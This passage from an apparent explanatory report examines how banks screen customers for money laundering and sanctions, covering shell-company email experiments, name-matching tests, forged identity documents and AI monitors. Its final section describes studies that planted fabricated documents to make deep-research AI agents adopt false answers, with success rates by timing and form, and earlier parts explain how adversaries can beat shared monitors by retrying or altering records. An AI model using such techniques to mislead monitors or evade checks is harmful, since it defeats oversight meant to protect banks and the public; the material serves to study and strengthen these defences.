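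The banks replied to 22.7 percent of the emails and mostly treated the companies alike. They refused more often when the company was Pakistani or the email demanded secrecy, but they did not ask riskier customers for more proof, though the FATF's "risk-based approach" requires it. They asked companies from tax havens for the owner's identification less often than they asked baseline companies. The 116 scholars of international political economy whom the researchers surveyed beforehand had expected much larger differences. *Banking bad?*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman's summary of the published article, reports that banks "only marginally differentiated—if they differentiated at all" between risky and harmless companies.

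The risk signals may have been weak. A consultancy in Bangladesh that works on education projects is not an obvious money launderer, and a bank that treated it like an Australian one was arguably being fair. The researchers say they took the signals from the FATF's own checklists rather than inventing them, but those checklists may not pick out the right customers. The experiment also can't show how many of these companies would have got an account, because an email exchange ends before most of a bank's checks begin.

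The turnover result suggests that the banks did not ignore risk out of greed, because they were no keener on the customer with $30 million. The researchers think that banks follow "organizational scripts", standard procedures that lead staff to respond the same way to very different customers. An AI monitor could vary its checks from one customer to the next without tiring, but if a bank simply gave it the existing manual, the monitor would apply the old script more consistently.

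About a third of the replies that asked for identity documents did not specify that the documents had to be the real owner's. The researchers counted a bank as non-compliant if it still hadn't asked for the owner's identification after repeated follow-up. Such a bank would have accepted Hale's passport without asking about Lorne.

### How the attempts add up

After one firm turns Lorne away, he can write to the next. If each firm independently accepts a bad customer with probability *p*, then all *n* firms refuse him with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so at least one accepts him with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. At the second round's rate of 10 percent, that probability is 65 percent for ten firms and 90 percent for 22.

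| Where the customer tries | Shopping count | Chance per approach | Success within ten tries | Tries for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax havens, first round | 25.2 | 4.0% | 33% | 57 |
| Developing countries, first round | 12 | 8.3% | 58% | 27 |
| All countries, second round | 10 | 10% | 65% | 22 |
| OECD countries, first round | 7.8 | 12.8% | 75% | 17 |

Even the strictest group in the table would eventually accept a customer who keeps trying. If firms cut the chance of acceptance to 1 percent per approach, the customer would need 230 tries for a 90 percent chance of success. That many tries is a real obstacle if each one requires a full application with supporting records, but a small one if each requires only an email. The error rate of a single check is therefore a poor measure of safety unless one also knows how many tries an adversary can make.

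The count treats silence as refusal. When the researchers asked the silent firms a harmless question, whether they were still in business, more than 90 percent ignored that too. Most silence therefore had nothing to do with risk, and an adversary who contacted only firms that answer strangers would succeed more often than the table shows. At the first round's rates, ten replies, rather than ten emails, would have a 92 percent chance of including at least one offer that required no identification.

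### If every firm uses the same AI

The calculation assumes that the firms make mistakes independently. The experiments predate today's AI monitors, so the effect of shared software is calculated here rather than measured.

Suppose ten banks use one AI monitor with identical rules, and it wrongly accepts one false application in ten. If it rejects Merrowby at the first bank, it will reject the same file at the other nine. Merrowby's chance of at least one acceptance is therefore 10 percent, compared with 65 percent if the banks decided independently. If only five banks share the monitor and the other five decide independently with the same error rate, Merrowby has the equivalent of six independent tries, and its chance is 1 − 0.9^6, or 47 percent.

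Adversaries who each apply to ten banks get one account on average, whether the banks screen independently or share a monitor. If the banks screen independently, about a third of adversaries get no account and most of the others get one or two. If the banks share a monitor, nine in ten adversaries get no account and the rest get all ten. A shared monitor could be worse for anti-money-laundering work, since launderers hide money by moving it between accounts.

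Lorne can also change the records he controls and apply again. If every new version of his file has its own one-in-ten chance of passing, the original sum still applies, with *n* now counting versions instead of banks, and the first version to pass will pass at every bank. A shared monitor therefore works well only against people who can't easily change their records. Real systems would fall somewhere between a shared monitor and independent ones, because banks set their own rules and a language model can give different answers to the same file on different runs.

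A shared supplier could correct a mistake at every bank at once. If contracts and privacy law allowed it to compare applications, it could also notice one company applying to ten banks, which no single bank can see.

If banks all use the same monitor, an honest customer wrongly rejected by one is likely to be rejected by the others. For example, if a monitor wrongly flags 5 percent of honest customers and ten banks turn away everyone it flags, one honest importer in twenty will be refused by all ten, and each new refusal may look like confirmation of the last. If the banks made mistakes at the same rate but independently, an honest importer turned away by one would almost certainly find another that accepted it.

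Buying ten different monitors would not make the banks fully independent, because all ten would look up Merrowby on the same register. If nothing else in the file contradicts the entry naming Hale as owner, a second monitor has no more basis for flagging it than the first.

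## How much do screening and transaction monitoring miss?

After a bank accepts Merrowby, it keeps screening the names on the account and monitoring the payments. Both checks produce alerts for staff to review. Screening is easier to test because a regulator can enter a sanctioned person's name into a bank's test system and see whether an alert appears.

### Matching a name to a list

A sanctions list identifies people and organizations whose assets banks must freeze. Because spellings vary, especially when names are converted from one alphabet to another, most screening software uses fuzzy matching, which scores how similar two names are and raises an alert when the score reaches a threshold.

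A simple way to score the similarity of two names is to count the fewest single-letter changes that turn one into the other, divide by the length of the longer name, and subtract the result from 1. Suppose a man named Aleksandr Ivanov is on a list. If he applies as "Alexander Ivanov", his name is three changes away from the listed one and 16 characters long, so it scores 1 − 3/16, or 0.81. An unrelated woman named Aleksandra Ivanova is two changes away in 18 characters and scores 0.89. A threshold of 0.85 would flag her and miss him. A threshold of 0.80 would catch him but also flag more unrelated people. Phonetic rules and lists of known spelling variants reduce the problem, and a date of birth can help to clear her.

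The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises British financial firms, has also found simpler failures. Its *Sanctions systems and controls in our firms* (2026) reports that titles in a name sometimes pulled the name's score below the threshold. Some systems skipped one-word names or names containing digits, and some failed on long names without raising an alert. Several firms had to ask their software supplier why. An earlier FCA review of more than 90 firms in 2022–23 found several that didn't understand how their supplier had calibrated the tool, according to the Payments Association's *FinCrime Dynamics newsletter*.

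### Regulators' tests

In 2024 Sweden's financial regulator gave 19 banks a file of 5,000 names from the United Nations and EU sanctions lists to run through their systems. Finansinspektionen's *In-depth analysis of banks' systems for sanctions screening* (2024) reports that customer-screening systems found 86.3 percent of the names on average when the spelling matched the lists. When the testers altered the names, the average fell to 63.9 percent.

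The median system found 99.3 percent of the unaltered names, though a few systems did badly. On altered names, the best system found 96.1 percent and the worst 5.0 percent. Larger banks generally did better, so weighting the results by number of customers raises the averages to 91.9 percent for unaltered names and 74.2 percent for altered ones.

Four of the weakest banks used the same product and detected an average of 55.5 percent of unaltered names and 27.8 percent of altered ones. The banks dispute these results, saying that their system could only screen names they had registered as customers, and that registration required separate first and last names, which the test file didn't provide. The objection is plausible, so the median is a safer guide than the average. If the results are right, they are an example of banks failing together because they share a supplier. But other banks that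 shared a system got different results from one another, so each bank's settings also matter.

Altered names also created more work. Systems raised an average of 4.0 alerts per correct match on unaltered names and 7.1 on altered ones. One system raised almost 50.

FIN-FSA (2026), the Finnish regulator, tested 17 banks and payment firms in 2025 with two files, one of unaltered names and one in which letters were missing or replaced, or the date of birth was different. Most firms did well on the unaltered file, but on the altered file only seven did well in customer screening and five in transaction screening. The public summary gives these verdicts without percentages. Firms that had outsourced system maintenance did worse on both files. CBUAE, the central bank of the United Arab Emirates, uses the same two-part test and has made it a permanent part of its supervision.

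Britain's results are harder to interpret. UK Finance, the banking trade body, says firms load a synthetic data set into their screening systems to see whether they identify sanctioned parties. The FCA reports that 90 percent of "alerts raised during testing" identified the right party when names matched exactly, and 75 percent when the spelling differed slightly. As worded, these are shares of alerts rather than of sanctioned names, so a system that missed half the names but was right every time it raised an alert would score 100 percent. The FCA may have meant the share of names found, but as published the figures aren't comparable with the Swedish ones.

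All these tests measure how well software recognizes a name it is given. They don't cover a sanctioned person who keeps his name out of the file, as Lorne does. Suppose a system catches 99.3 percent (the Swedish median) of sanctioned people who apply under their own names, but half of all sanctioned people use a front director. It would detect about 50 percent of sanctioned people overall. Nobody knows what proportion use a front director.

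### Two failures in real banks

The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) to Starling Bank, an app-based British bank, describes a configuration error that lasted from July 2017 to January 2023. Because of it, Starling compared individual customers with only 39 of the 3,088 people on the sanctions list, those with British citizenship or residency. In the last seven months, the system raised no sanctions alerts for individual customers. The bank discovered the problem only through an internal review, and it had no regular figures on alert numbers that could have exposed it sooner.

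After correcting the setting, Starling screened its 3.5 million customers again and got about 48,000 alerts. Even if every alert was false and concerned a different customer, only 1.4 percent of customers would have been wrongly flagged, but staff still had to review all the alerts. A separate review of almost 4 million past payments produced 795,712 alerts, or about one for every five payments. At least one sanctioned person had opened an account. The FCA fined the bank nearly £29 million for its weak sanctions controls and for opening accounts for high-risk customers after agreeing not to.

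In the other case, the system was working but did not recognize a different spelling of a sanctioned person's name. *Imposition of Monetary Penalty* (2026), from OFSI, the Treasury office that enforces British financial sanctions, describes an account that a sanctioned British citizen opened with a UK passport on February 6, 2023, at Halifax, part of Bank of Scotland. The passport used common alternative spellings of Russian names that differed from those on the sanctions list, and it left out a middle name, so screening raised no alert.

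The next day, the bank's separate check for politically exposed persons did raise an alert, because the commercial list behind that check included the spelling of the name used in the passport. On February 20 a reviewer found that the customer had been on sanctions lists, but concluded that both Britain and the EU had removed the name, when only the EU had. The account received another £75,000 before the bank restricted it on February 24. Bank of Scotland processed 24 payments worth £77,383 in all, and OFSI fined it £160,000.

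No one had to falsify a record for this customer to pass the bank's sanctions screening. The bank had the right spelling, but in a list that the screening didn't use. An AI monitor that read both lists together might well have caught the customer.

Both banks found their own mistakes and reported them. Such cases show how screening can fail, but not how often, because a bank that never discovers its failure has nothing to report. The FCA found that 95 percent of firms that screened their customers had identified no true match since 2022. Many may have had no sanctioned customers, but a firm whose system had failed as Starling's did would also report no matches.

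### Monitoring payments

In transaction monitoring, a bank has to decide what suspicious activity looks like, because there is no official list to compare payments with. In a rule-based system, staff write rules that might flag several cash deposits just below a reporting threshold, or an account that receives a large sum and quickly sends it on. As in name matching, changing a rule's threshold to miss fewer cases produces more false alarms. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority's *Thematic Review of Transaction Monitoring Systems and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) examined banks' data quality and threshold setting as well as their choice of scenarios.

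A learned system instead finds patterns in past data. It may train on cases that investigators marked as suspicious or harmless, or look for payments that differ from a customer's usual behavior. Some models analyze a whole network of accounts linked by payments instead of one customer at a time. According to *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (Torres, Cheng and Hu, 2026), such models are hard to build because suspicious cases are rare, the data are noisy, and real bank transactions are confidential, so researchers mostly test on synthetic data.

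Both methods can use what the customer has told the bank. If Merrowby overstated its turnover, larger payments through its account would look normal. But a false declaration can also expose a customer if the payments don't fit it. The FCA describes a new customer of a retail bank whose payment messages contained nothing alarming. The bank's monitoring flagged that the customer's declared business didn't match the companies paying it, which had links to regional oil transport. Further checks pointed to suspected Russian fuel sales. In another case, a bank stopped a repeat payment for controlled goods bound for Russia, then found that a similar earlier payment had gone through because a logistics company in a third country had obscured the destination.

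Analysts then triage each alert, deciding whether to dismiss, watch or escalate it. Torres and colleagues built a language-model system for this step. It collects the bank's policies, the customer's profile and the relevant transactions, and the model must cite this evidence for its recommendation. The system then changes a key fact, for example by removing a link to a risky company, and checks whether the recommendation changes accordingly.

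On synthetic data, 98 percent of the citations were valid, and the system's F1 score for escalation was 0.62 out of 1. F1 combines the share of suspicious alerts the system escalated with the share of its escalations that were correct. A valid citation may still point to a false entry, a limitation that also applies to Nie and colleagues' faithfulness score.

Synthetic payments have another weakness as a test. An FCA project planted known laundering patterns in artificial data (FCA, 2026). According to the trade publication A-Team Insight, the project warned that firms could tune their systems to these patterns without getting better at detecting others. The FCA recommends using synthetic data to complement real data.

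### Searching the news

Adverse-media screening could find criminals who are not on any list. *An Agentic LLM Framework for Adverse Media Screening in AML Compliance* (February 2026) describes a web-search agent that reads the top ten results for each name. Its language model grades the person's activities and rates whether each page describes the right person and how negative it is. The model then gives an overall score from 0 to 1 for the risk of doing business with that person.

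The researchers tested four groups: prolific computer scientists (the "clean" group), politically exposed persons, people on regulators' watchlists, and people under US sanctions. The table gives each group's average overall score.

| Group | Grok 4.1 Fast | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4.1-Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer scientists | 0.015 | 0.028 | 0.029 |
| Politically exposed persons | 0.073 | 0.087 | 0.063 |
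| Regulatory watchlists | 0.179 | 0.169 | 0.167 |
| US sanctions list | 0.863 | 0.819 | 0.730 |

All three models clearly separated sanctioned people from computer scientists, but this is an easy comparison because sanctions are public and a search for a sanctioned person's name may well return the announcement. The watchlist group is a harder test and closer to ordinary due diligence. It included people whom regulators had fined or banned, yet the average score was below 0.2. The group was mixed and some entries may have been minor, so a low average isn't necessarily wrong, but a bank would need a low threshold to catch many of these people. The paper doesn't set a threshold or report detection and false-alarm rates.

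Nobody in the test was trying to hide. The researchers searched for each person by a name on a public list and didn't test aliases, front directors or pages planted to mislead the agent. The agent reads only English and, by the paper's own account, will miss articles that rank too low in the search results.

### A failure that hardly changes the total

Suppose a bank has 1,000,000 customers, of whom 1,000 are illicit. Its monitor flags 80 percent of the illicit customers and wrongly flags 2 percent of the 999,000 honest ones. That gives 800 true alerts and 19,980 false ones. About 96 percent of the alerts are false because honest customers are so much more common. For half the alerts to be true, the monitor would have to wrongly flag only 0.08 percent of honest customers.

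Now suppose the illicit customers learn to falsify the records that the monitor reads, and detection falls to 20 percent.

| | Detection at 80% | Detection at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| True alerts | 800 | 200 |
| False alerts | 19,980 | 19,980 |
| Total alerts | 20,780 | 20,180 |
| Share of alerts that are true | 3.8% | 1.0% |
| Illicit customers missed | 200 | 800 |

The bank now misses four times as many illicit customers, but total alerts have fallen by only 2.9 percent. A drop in the false-alarm rate from 2 to 1.94 percent would reduce the total by the same amount. Managers could easily mistake the change for ordinary variation or even an improvement. Monitoring the total would not reveal this failure, though it would have revealed a breakdown like Starling's, where alerts fell to zero.

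Confirmed cases are a better warning sign, and the FCA says firms commonly track true matches in sanctions screening. In this example, confirmed cases could fall from 800 to 200. But investigators don't confirm every true alert, and they may be reading the same falsified records as the monitor. Confirmed cases also fall when fewer criminals apply or when investigators are rushed. At one bank the FCA reviewed, analysts under pressure to meet targets skipped required escalation steps and missed a sanctioned ship owner. Analysts who see 25 false alerts for every true one may well be tempted to do the same.

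### Why nobody knows the real detection rate

The detection rate is the share of illicit customers that a bank catches. The bank can count the ones it catches, but it learns about the ones it misses only when something else exposes them, such as a police investigation or a leak. If a machine-learning model's training data mark every customer who never raised suspicion as honest, the model learns to accept customers like the ones the bank missed.

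Regulators get around this by planting cases of their own, as the political scientists did when they emailed firms that sell companies. This gives a true detection rate for the planted cases, but real adversaries can choose their methods after seeing what works, and testers have to guess which methods they will choose.

A bank could also investigate customers at random, including those who raised no alert. When the monitor in the example detects 80 percent of illicit customers, it misses 200, or about one in 4,900 unflagged customers. When detection falls to 20 percent, about one in 1,200 unflagged customers is illicit. If the bank fully investigated 5,000 unflagged customers, it would expect to find one illicit customer before the drop and four after it. Chance could hide a difference that small, and the investigators would have to be thorough enough to discover that Hale was only a front.

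### The share of criminal money that courts confiscate

People sometimes judge the whole system by official estimates of confiscation. The best-known European estimate, from Europol's *Criminal Asset Recovery in the EU* (2016), is that authorities froze 2.2 percent of criminal proceeds and confiscated 1.1 percent between 2010 and 2014.

Europol surveyed the national offices that trace criminal assets. Twenty-one gave figures for frozen assets and 15 for confiscated ones. Europol averaged the amounts, expressed them as a share of the responding countries' economic output, and applied that share to the whole EU. This gave about €2.4 billion frozen and €1.2 billion confiscated a year. Europol then divided each figure by about €110 billion, a research estimate of what illegal markets in the EU earned annually.

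Both halves of the calculation are weak. To be conservative, Europol excluded the highest and lowest figures before averaging. The excluded high figure for frozen assets was between €4.4 billion and €9.1 billion every year, more than Europol's estimate for the entire EU. If that money was all frozen during the year, one office froze 4 to 8 percent of the estimated proceeds. But Europol notes that some offices reported all the assets they held at the time, not just those frozen that year, which may explain such large figures. National definitions also differed, and some countries left out money they had returned to victims.

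The estimate of proceeds is even less certain. Europol warns that many such estimates are "mythical numbers", the economist Peter Reuter's phrase for figures with unclear data and methods. It also cites a 2011 estimate by the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime that, for 2009, crime earned $2.1 trillion worldwide and authorities seized about 0.2 percent of laundered proceeds. This percentage isn't directly comparable with Europol's, because Europol divided by all criminal proceeds and the UN office by the laundered part.

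Europol's figures stayed in use after their data became dated. *Commission Assesses EU's Asset Recovery and Confiscation Regime* (Wahl, 2020) reports that the European Commission was still using them in June 2020. A more recent paper from Cyprus's presidency of the EU Council, seen by Agence Europe, puts organized crime's income at €139 billion a year or more and the confiscation rate below 2 percent. These numbers are consistent with Europol's estimate but too imprecise to show whether anything has improved.

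Even an accurate confiscation rate would be a poor measure of how well monitors work. Before a court can confiscate anything, a bank must report its suspicion, the police must investigate, and prosecutors must trace the money and win the case. Suppose all illicit customers hold equal sums. If monitors flagged 80 percent of them and courts confiscated the money of one flagged customer in 80, the confiscation rate would be 1 percent. It would also be 1 percent if monitors flagged 20 percent and courts confiscated the money of one flagged customer in 20.

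## Can software tell a forged document from a genuine one?

Screening a name against a sanctions list is useful only if the name belongs to the customer. A bank that opens accounts online usually takes the name from a picture of an identity document, and often compares the portrait with a selfie. An applicant with a convincing picture of someone else's passport can get past the list without using an unusual spelling.

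### Three kinds of forgery

*From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (Das, C and Ramachandra, 2026) reviews 53 publications on forged identity documents and covers three kinds of attack. In a presentation attack, the applicant shows the camera a fake, such as a printed copy, a counterfeit plastic card or a picture of a card on another screen. In an injection attack, the applicant bypasses the camera and feeds an image or video directly into the bank's checking process. In the third kind, a generative AI model produces the document, either from scratch or by changing the face or text in a picture of a real one.

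These kinds overlap. Someone can print an AI-made card on plastic and hold it up to the camera, or send the same picture straight into the app. The route determines which clues the bank has left to check.

### What detectors look for

Photographing a screen produces moiré patterns, wavy bands that appear when the screen's pixel grid interferes with the camera's. Printing leaves a pattern of tiny dots. A detector trained on many examples can learn to recognize both, but neither appears in an injected image, because nobody photographed a screen or a printout. For those images, the detector has to find signs of editing, such as a patch whose camera noise differs from the rest of the picture, a blurred edge around the portrait, or letters with the wrong spacing.

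Careful forgers can suppress these signs too. Das and colleagues describe the DeepID challenge, a 2025 competition in which 26 teams tried to detect manipulated identity documents. Two standard image-forensics tools had average error rates of roughly 37 to 58 percent on swapped faces. Random guessing would give 50 percent. No team's software reliably located small changes to text where the edges blended smoothly into the background.

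The script on a document can also help reveal a forgery. Das and colleagues tested AI image editing on 200 text fields in English, Chinese and Bengali. The models produced correct characters in 98 percent of the English fields, 12 percent of the Chinese and 6 percent of the Bengali. A bank might therefore catch a forged Bangladeshi card by its malformed letters, but a forged British driving license would rarely contain such mistakes.

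*Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?* (Vinogradov, 2026) is more reassuring. Vinogradov examined pictures from several public image generators as a document examiner would, and concluded that they copy a document's general look but not the traces of its manufacture, such as the grain of iridescent ink. The study is one expert's judgment and gives no error rates. Its standard is also stricter than that of many online checks, because fine texture may not survive a compressed phone photograph, so a fake that Vinogradov would catch could still fool a bank's software.

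The two papers also differ on OnlyFake, an underground site that sold pictures of fake passports and driving licenses for about $15 each. Its operator pleaded guilty after selling more than 10,000 of them. Das and colleagues call the documents AI-generated. Vinogradov suspects that the site mostly filled in templates with ordinary editing software and used AI for details such as portraits. For a bank, the price matters more than the method. A physical passport is hard to counterfeit, but applicants who only have to send a picture don't need a physical one.

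### Two error rates and a threshold

A detector gives each document a score, and the bank sets the threshold for rejection. Researchers measure two kinds of error. The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of fakes that the system accepts, or 100 percent minus the detection rate. The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of genuine documents that it rejects, or the false-alarm rate. As in name matching, a stricter threshold lowers APCER and raises BPCER. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the two are equal.

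Das and colleagues ran their own test on cards that no model had seen. They made 140 synthetic cards with generative editing, printed them on plastic and photographed them with four devices, which gave 560 pictures of fakes. They added 136 pictures of genuine documents. In June 2026 they tested four general-purpose models from OpenAI and Google that can read images on these pictures. They also tested five specialist or research detectors.

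According to their abstract, even the strongest public models accepted more than 25 percent of the fakes "under security-oriented operating conditions". The detailed results differ slightly. The models accepted between 24 and 37 percent of the fakes at the default threshold, which is not especially strict. In the security-oriented settings, the testers tightened the threshold until only a fixed, small share of fakes got through, which made the models reject more genuine documents. When that share was 1 percent, every model rejected more than 70 percent of the genuine documents.

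GPT-5 had the lowest equal error rate, at 13.8 percent. If a bank received 100,000 documents and 2.5 percent were fraudulent, 2,500 would be fake. That 2.5 percent rate comes from *The Professionalization of Fraud*, a November 2026 report by Entrust, which sells identity checks.

| Threshold for GPT-5 | Fakes accepted, of 2,500 | Genuine documents rejected, of 97,500 |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 929 | 5,733 |
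| Lets 10% of fakes through | 250 | 25,808 |
| Lets 5% of fakes through | 125 | 31,541 |
| Lets 1% of fakes through | 25 | 76,284 |

A bank could not run this check without human help at any threshold in the table. At the default threshold, more than a third of the fakes get through, and nearly four in five of the documents rejected are genuine. The strictest threshold stops almost every fake but also turns away most honest customers.

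The test was small, and pictures of the same card aren't independent of one another. Newer models may do better. But every fake was a printed card in front of a camera, so the results don't cover injected images, which lack the traces of printing that can reveal a fake.

### Benchmarks and real use

Das and colleagues use the term "Reality Gap" for the difference between the conditions in which researchers test detectors and those in which banks use them. Privacy law restricts the sharing of real identity documents, so researchers mostly train and test on mock-ups. Only one of the public data sets in the survey contains material from real documents, and it consists of small patches of cards from 30 people. A detector trained on mock-ups may learn to recognize their template instead of the marks of a genuine card. Most of the data sets also leave out injected images, so a detector can score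 well without being tested on one.

Published error rates for forgery detectors vary widely. One detector had an equal error rate of 0 percent on a public data set it hadn't seen before, but the rates were 11 and 22 percent in competitions that tested detectors across data sets. DINOv2, a general image model, had a rate as low as 4.3 percent in work by Tapia and Busch and 29.4 percent in a test by Das and colleagues, though the two studies used different training and documents. In the competitions, detectors trained on companies' large private collections did much better than those trained on public data. That suggests commercial products could outperform the research models, but outsiders can't check results on private data.

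Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reports on seven commercial systems that the US Department of Homeland Security tested in its Remote Identity Validation Rally. One met the target for rejecting fakes and another met the target for accepting genuine documents, but none met both. Microblink's *Separating Signal from Noise* (2026) adds that the tests used more than 2,000 documents between July 2025 and January 2026, and that nearly half the systems did no better than chance. Microblink sells document checks and may benefit from doubts about its competitors, but its account is consistent with Biometric Update's.

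The department kept the seven systems anonymous, so a bank can't learn from the results whether its own supplier did well. According to Biometric Update's *DHS S&T invites applications for ID document authenticity track of RIVR*, checking whether documents were authentic had proved a major challenge in an earlier round, and the department had not published that round's full results when it invited companies to the next.

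Detectors already in use also miss fakes that nobody knows about. In a 2026 study described by Das and colleagues, Jinxing Li and colleagues grouped 20,448 real-world Canadian identity documents by visual similarity and found 276 fraudulent cards, 222 of which existing detectors had missed. Because the method was designed to find new types of fraud, its results don't give a general miss rate. They do show the advantage of comparing applicants' documents with one another, since a forger who reuses a production method leaves the same traces on every card.

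### AI-made faces

A convincing fake identity document also needs a portrait. In *Beyond Generation*, Salamon, Franqueira and Li (2026) tested whether six multimodal models, which process both images and text, could recognize AI-made portraits. Each model classified 50 real photographs and 50 portraits from each of seven image generators, one picture at a time.

Accuracy depended heavily on which generator made the picture. The six models averaged 80.6 percent on portraits from Flux.2 Pro but only 50.4 percent on those from Gemini 3, about the same as guessing. The best detector, GPT-5.2, averaged 78.8 percent across all the generators and 65.8 percent on Gemini 3.

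In a second experiment, the models saw a real photograph beside an AI-made one and had to pick the fake. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose slightly, to 82.5 percent. Gemini 2.5's fell to 45.5 percent, and to 21.3 percent when the fake came from Gemini 3.

The test images are clean studio-style portraits. The accuracy tables don't list results for the real photographs separately, so they don't show how often each model would flag an honest customer's photo as fake in the single-picture test. The figures may also depend on the test procedure. In a third experiment, on watermarks, Gemini recognized 94 percent of a set of Gemini portraits. According to the paper, the first two experiments used the same set, but Gemini models did much worse in them. The researchers chose the models in December 2025, and companies have since released newer detectors and generators. A bank that relied on such a detector would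 have to retest it whenever a new generator came out.

Some image generators put an invisible watermark in their pictures, which could make the pictures easier to recognize. Das and colleagues warn that these watermarks can disappear when someone alters or converts the file, and some systems never check for them.

### Checking what the document says

Software can also check a document's contents instead of its pixels. *Generation of Programmatic Rules for Document Forgery Detection Using Large Language Models* (Schmidberger, Eberhardinger and colleagues, 2025) describes work on a verification system, using data from the criminal investigation office of the German state of Baden-Württemberg. The system runs "plausibility checks", short programs that compare a document's details with known facts. One checks that the issue date isn't in the future, another that it fell on a working day in the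 issuing country, and another that no other document in the database has the same number. The most complicated check fits a line relating the numbers of all documents of one type to their issue dates. If an office numbers its passports in order, a passport dated 2020 with a number from the 2015 range falls far from the line.

These rule-based checks don't depend on how the picture reached the system, so they could in principle work on an injected image too. An expert can also read the rule and see why it raised a warning, which is harder with a neural network's score. A genuine document can break a rule, so a warning doesn't prove forgery. The system leaves the conclusion to human experts.

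Engineers normally write the rules by hand. Schmidberger and colleagues trained small language models to write them from plain-language descriptions. The models had to run locally because the police data had to stay on site. Under strict scoring, the best models produced the correct result for 26 percent of the easier rules and 30 percent of the harder ones. Larger models would probably do better, but an expert would still need to review each rule.

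Plausibility checks catch forgers who don't know an issuing office's habits, but not one who copies the number and dates from a real passport, unless the original is in the same database. A stronger check would read the passport's chip, which holds data that the issuing office has digitally signed, but many online checks cover only the printed page.

### How common are AI-made forgeries?

Most of the figures on forged documents come from companies that sell detection products. These companies count the fakes that their own products caught, so a rise can mean more fraud, better detection or more customers.

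Sumsub, which sells identity checks, recorded almost no AI-assisted document forgeries in 2024, but they made up 2 percent of the fake documents it found in 2025, according to *How identity fraud is changing in the age of AI*, by Sumsub executives Cloud, Brovin and Severyukhin. Inscribe, which checks documents for lenders and other firms, reports in *1 in 16 documents flagged as fraudulent* that AI-generated document fraud grew nearly fivefold between April and December 2025, though its share was still below 5 percent.

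In Entrust's figures for September 2025 to August 2026, physical counterfeits made up 61.1 percent of document fraud. Digital forgeries made up 28.4 percent, down from 57.5 percent two years earlier. The figures don't separate AI-made fakes from others. Some of the digital forgeries may involve AI, and a forger could also use AI to design a card before printing it, but the figures don't suggest that AI has replaced physical counterfeiting.

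AU10TIX, another seller of identity checks, reported that AI identity fraud was surpassing forgery in the first quarter of 2026 (Porter, *AU10TIX Report Finds AI Identity Fraud Surpassing Forgery*). Its measure of AI fraud may be broader than the other companies' counts of AI-made documents, since the report also covers deepfakes on dating sites. The figures from Sumsub and Inscribe better fit the question of forged documents, and they put the AI-made share at a few percent in 2025, growing quickly from almost nothing.

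That share is probably an underestimate. Inscribe's *What does AI-generated document fraud look like in 2026?* counts only documents made entirely by AI, not genuine ones in which AI changed a few fields, such as the balance on a bank statement. Inscribe finds these altered documents harder to catch because most of their content is correct.

Entrust reports that the volume of injection attacks rose 224 percent in a year but their rate rose only 40 percent. If both figures use the same definition, Entrust must have run about 2.3 times as many checks as the year before, which would explain much of the increase in volume.

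### Genuine documents

Entrust also found that a significant share of injected material consists of real photographs, videos and documents submitted by someone other than their owner. Forensic analysis can't expose this, because the images are authentic. Entrust recommends also checking the device and the session to establish whether the picture came from a live camera.

Even that wouldn't help with a front director, who uses his own phone, face and passport. Better detectors may encourage adversaries to find such people. Entrust reports that social engineering, in which fraudsters manipulate real customers or employees, grew from 0.34 to 4.06 percent of reported fraud in two years. It attributes the growth partly to better document checks.

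If Lorne had fabricated the bank letter in Merrowby's file, a perfect forgery detector would catch it, but he could leave the letter out or deceive an officer at the other bank into writing a real one. The rest of the file would pass, including the false line naming Hale as owner, because image forensics can test whether a document came from its stated source but not whether someone lied to that source.

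## Do AI agents accept fabricated evidence?

Unlike image forensics tools, a language model reads what a document claims, so it might catch a falsified record that looks perfect but conflicts with other evidence. In 2026, several research teams tested this ability by planting false material where AI agents would read it. The agents wrote research reports, recommended products or shopped for a user rather than working as monitors, but like monitors, they had to decide whether to believe what strangers had written.

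### One false document

A deep-research agent answers a question by planning searches, reading the results and writing a long report with sources. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested in *Is Deep Research Reliable?* whether a false document could change the report's conclusion. They took 100 tasks from an existing benchmark and had a language model invent a false answer to each. One task is to explain how to simulate a catalyst in an electric field when its orientation is uncertain. The invented answer is that a chemistry program gained a feature in 2024 that solves the problem, and that 92 percent of research groups in the area have adopted it.

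The same model then wrote documents supporting each false answer. These took the form of scientific papers, news articles, blogs or social media posts, and their publishers varied in apparent authority. Five language models with web access checked every document, and the researchers kept only those that all five judged misleading. After a further quality check, 5,933 remained. The researchers also confirmed by hand that all 100 answers were false.

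Next, they planted documents in the material that seven research systems would read. Six combined an open-source agent program (DeerFlow or WebThinker) with one of three language models (DeepSeek-V4 Pro, Qwen3.5-397B or Intern-S1-Pro). The seventh was Google's Gemini Deep Research, which received the documents as local files and could still search the web. A report counted as a failure only if it endorsed the false answer as its own conclusion.

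Without planted documents, the six open-source systems never reached the false answers. With one planted document, they adopted the false answer in 54.7 percent of reports on average. Gemini Deep Research did so in 27 percent of reports with one planted document and 54 percent with three.

The table gives averages for the six open-source systems. Except where the number of documents varied, each run used up to three.

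| What the researchers varied | Reports that adopted the false answer |
|---|---|
| Number of documents | None 0%, one 54.7%, two 59.5%, three 61.0%, five 58.3% |
| When the agent first met them | First search 40.5%, later searches 44.2%, just before writing 85.5% |
| Apparent authority of the publisher | High 61.0%, medium 57.7%, low 46.2% |
| Form | Paper 61.0%, blog 53.0%, news article 44.0%, social media post 37.5% |
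| Place in the search results | Front 66.2%, spread out 65.5%, back 64.5% |

Timing had the largest effect. Agents accepted fabricated documents less often when they saw them early, possibly because they still had time to find evidence against them. Due diligence often ends with a document that the bank requested to fill a gap in the customer's file, and the customer writes or chooses it knowing what the bank wants to see. If monitors behave like these research agents, they could give that document too much weight.

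For the open-source systems, at least, a document's form mattered more than its publisher's standing. This is a problem for a bank, because a language model can imitate the layout and tone of a formal document at almost no cost. The publisher's standing had more effect on Gemini Deep Research, which adopted the false answer in 54 percent of reports when the source seemed highly authoritative and 8 percent when it seemed obscure.

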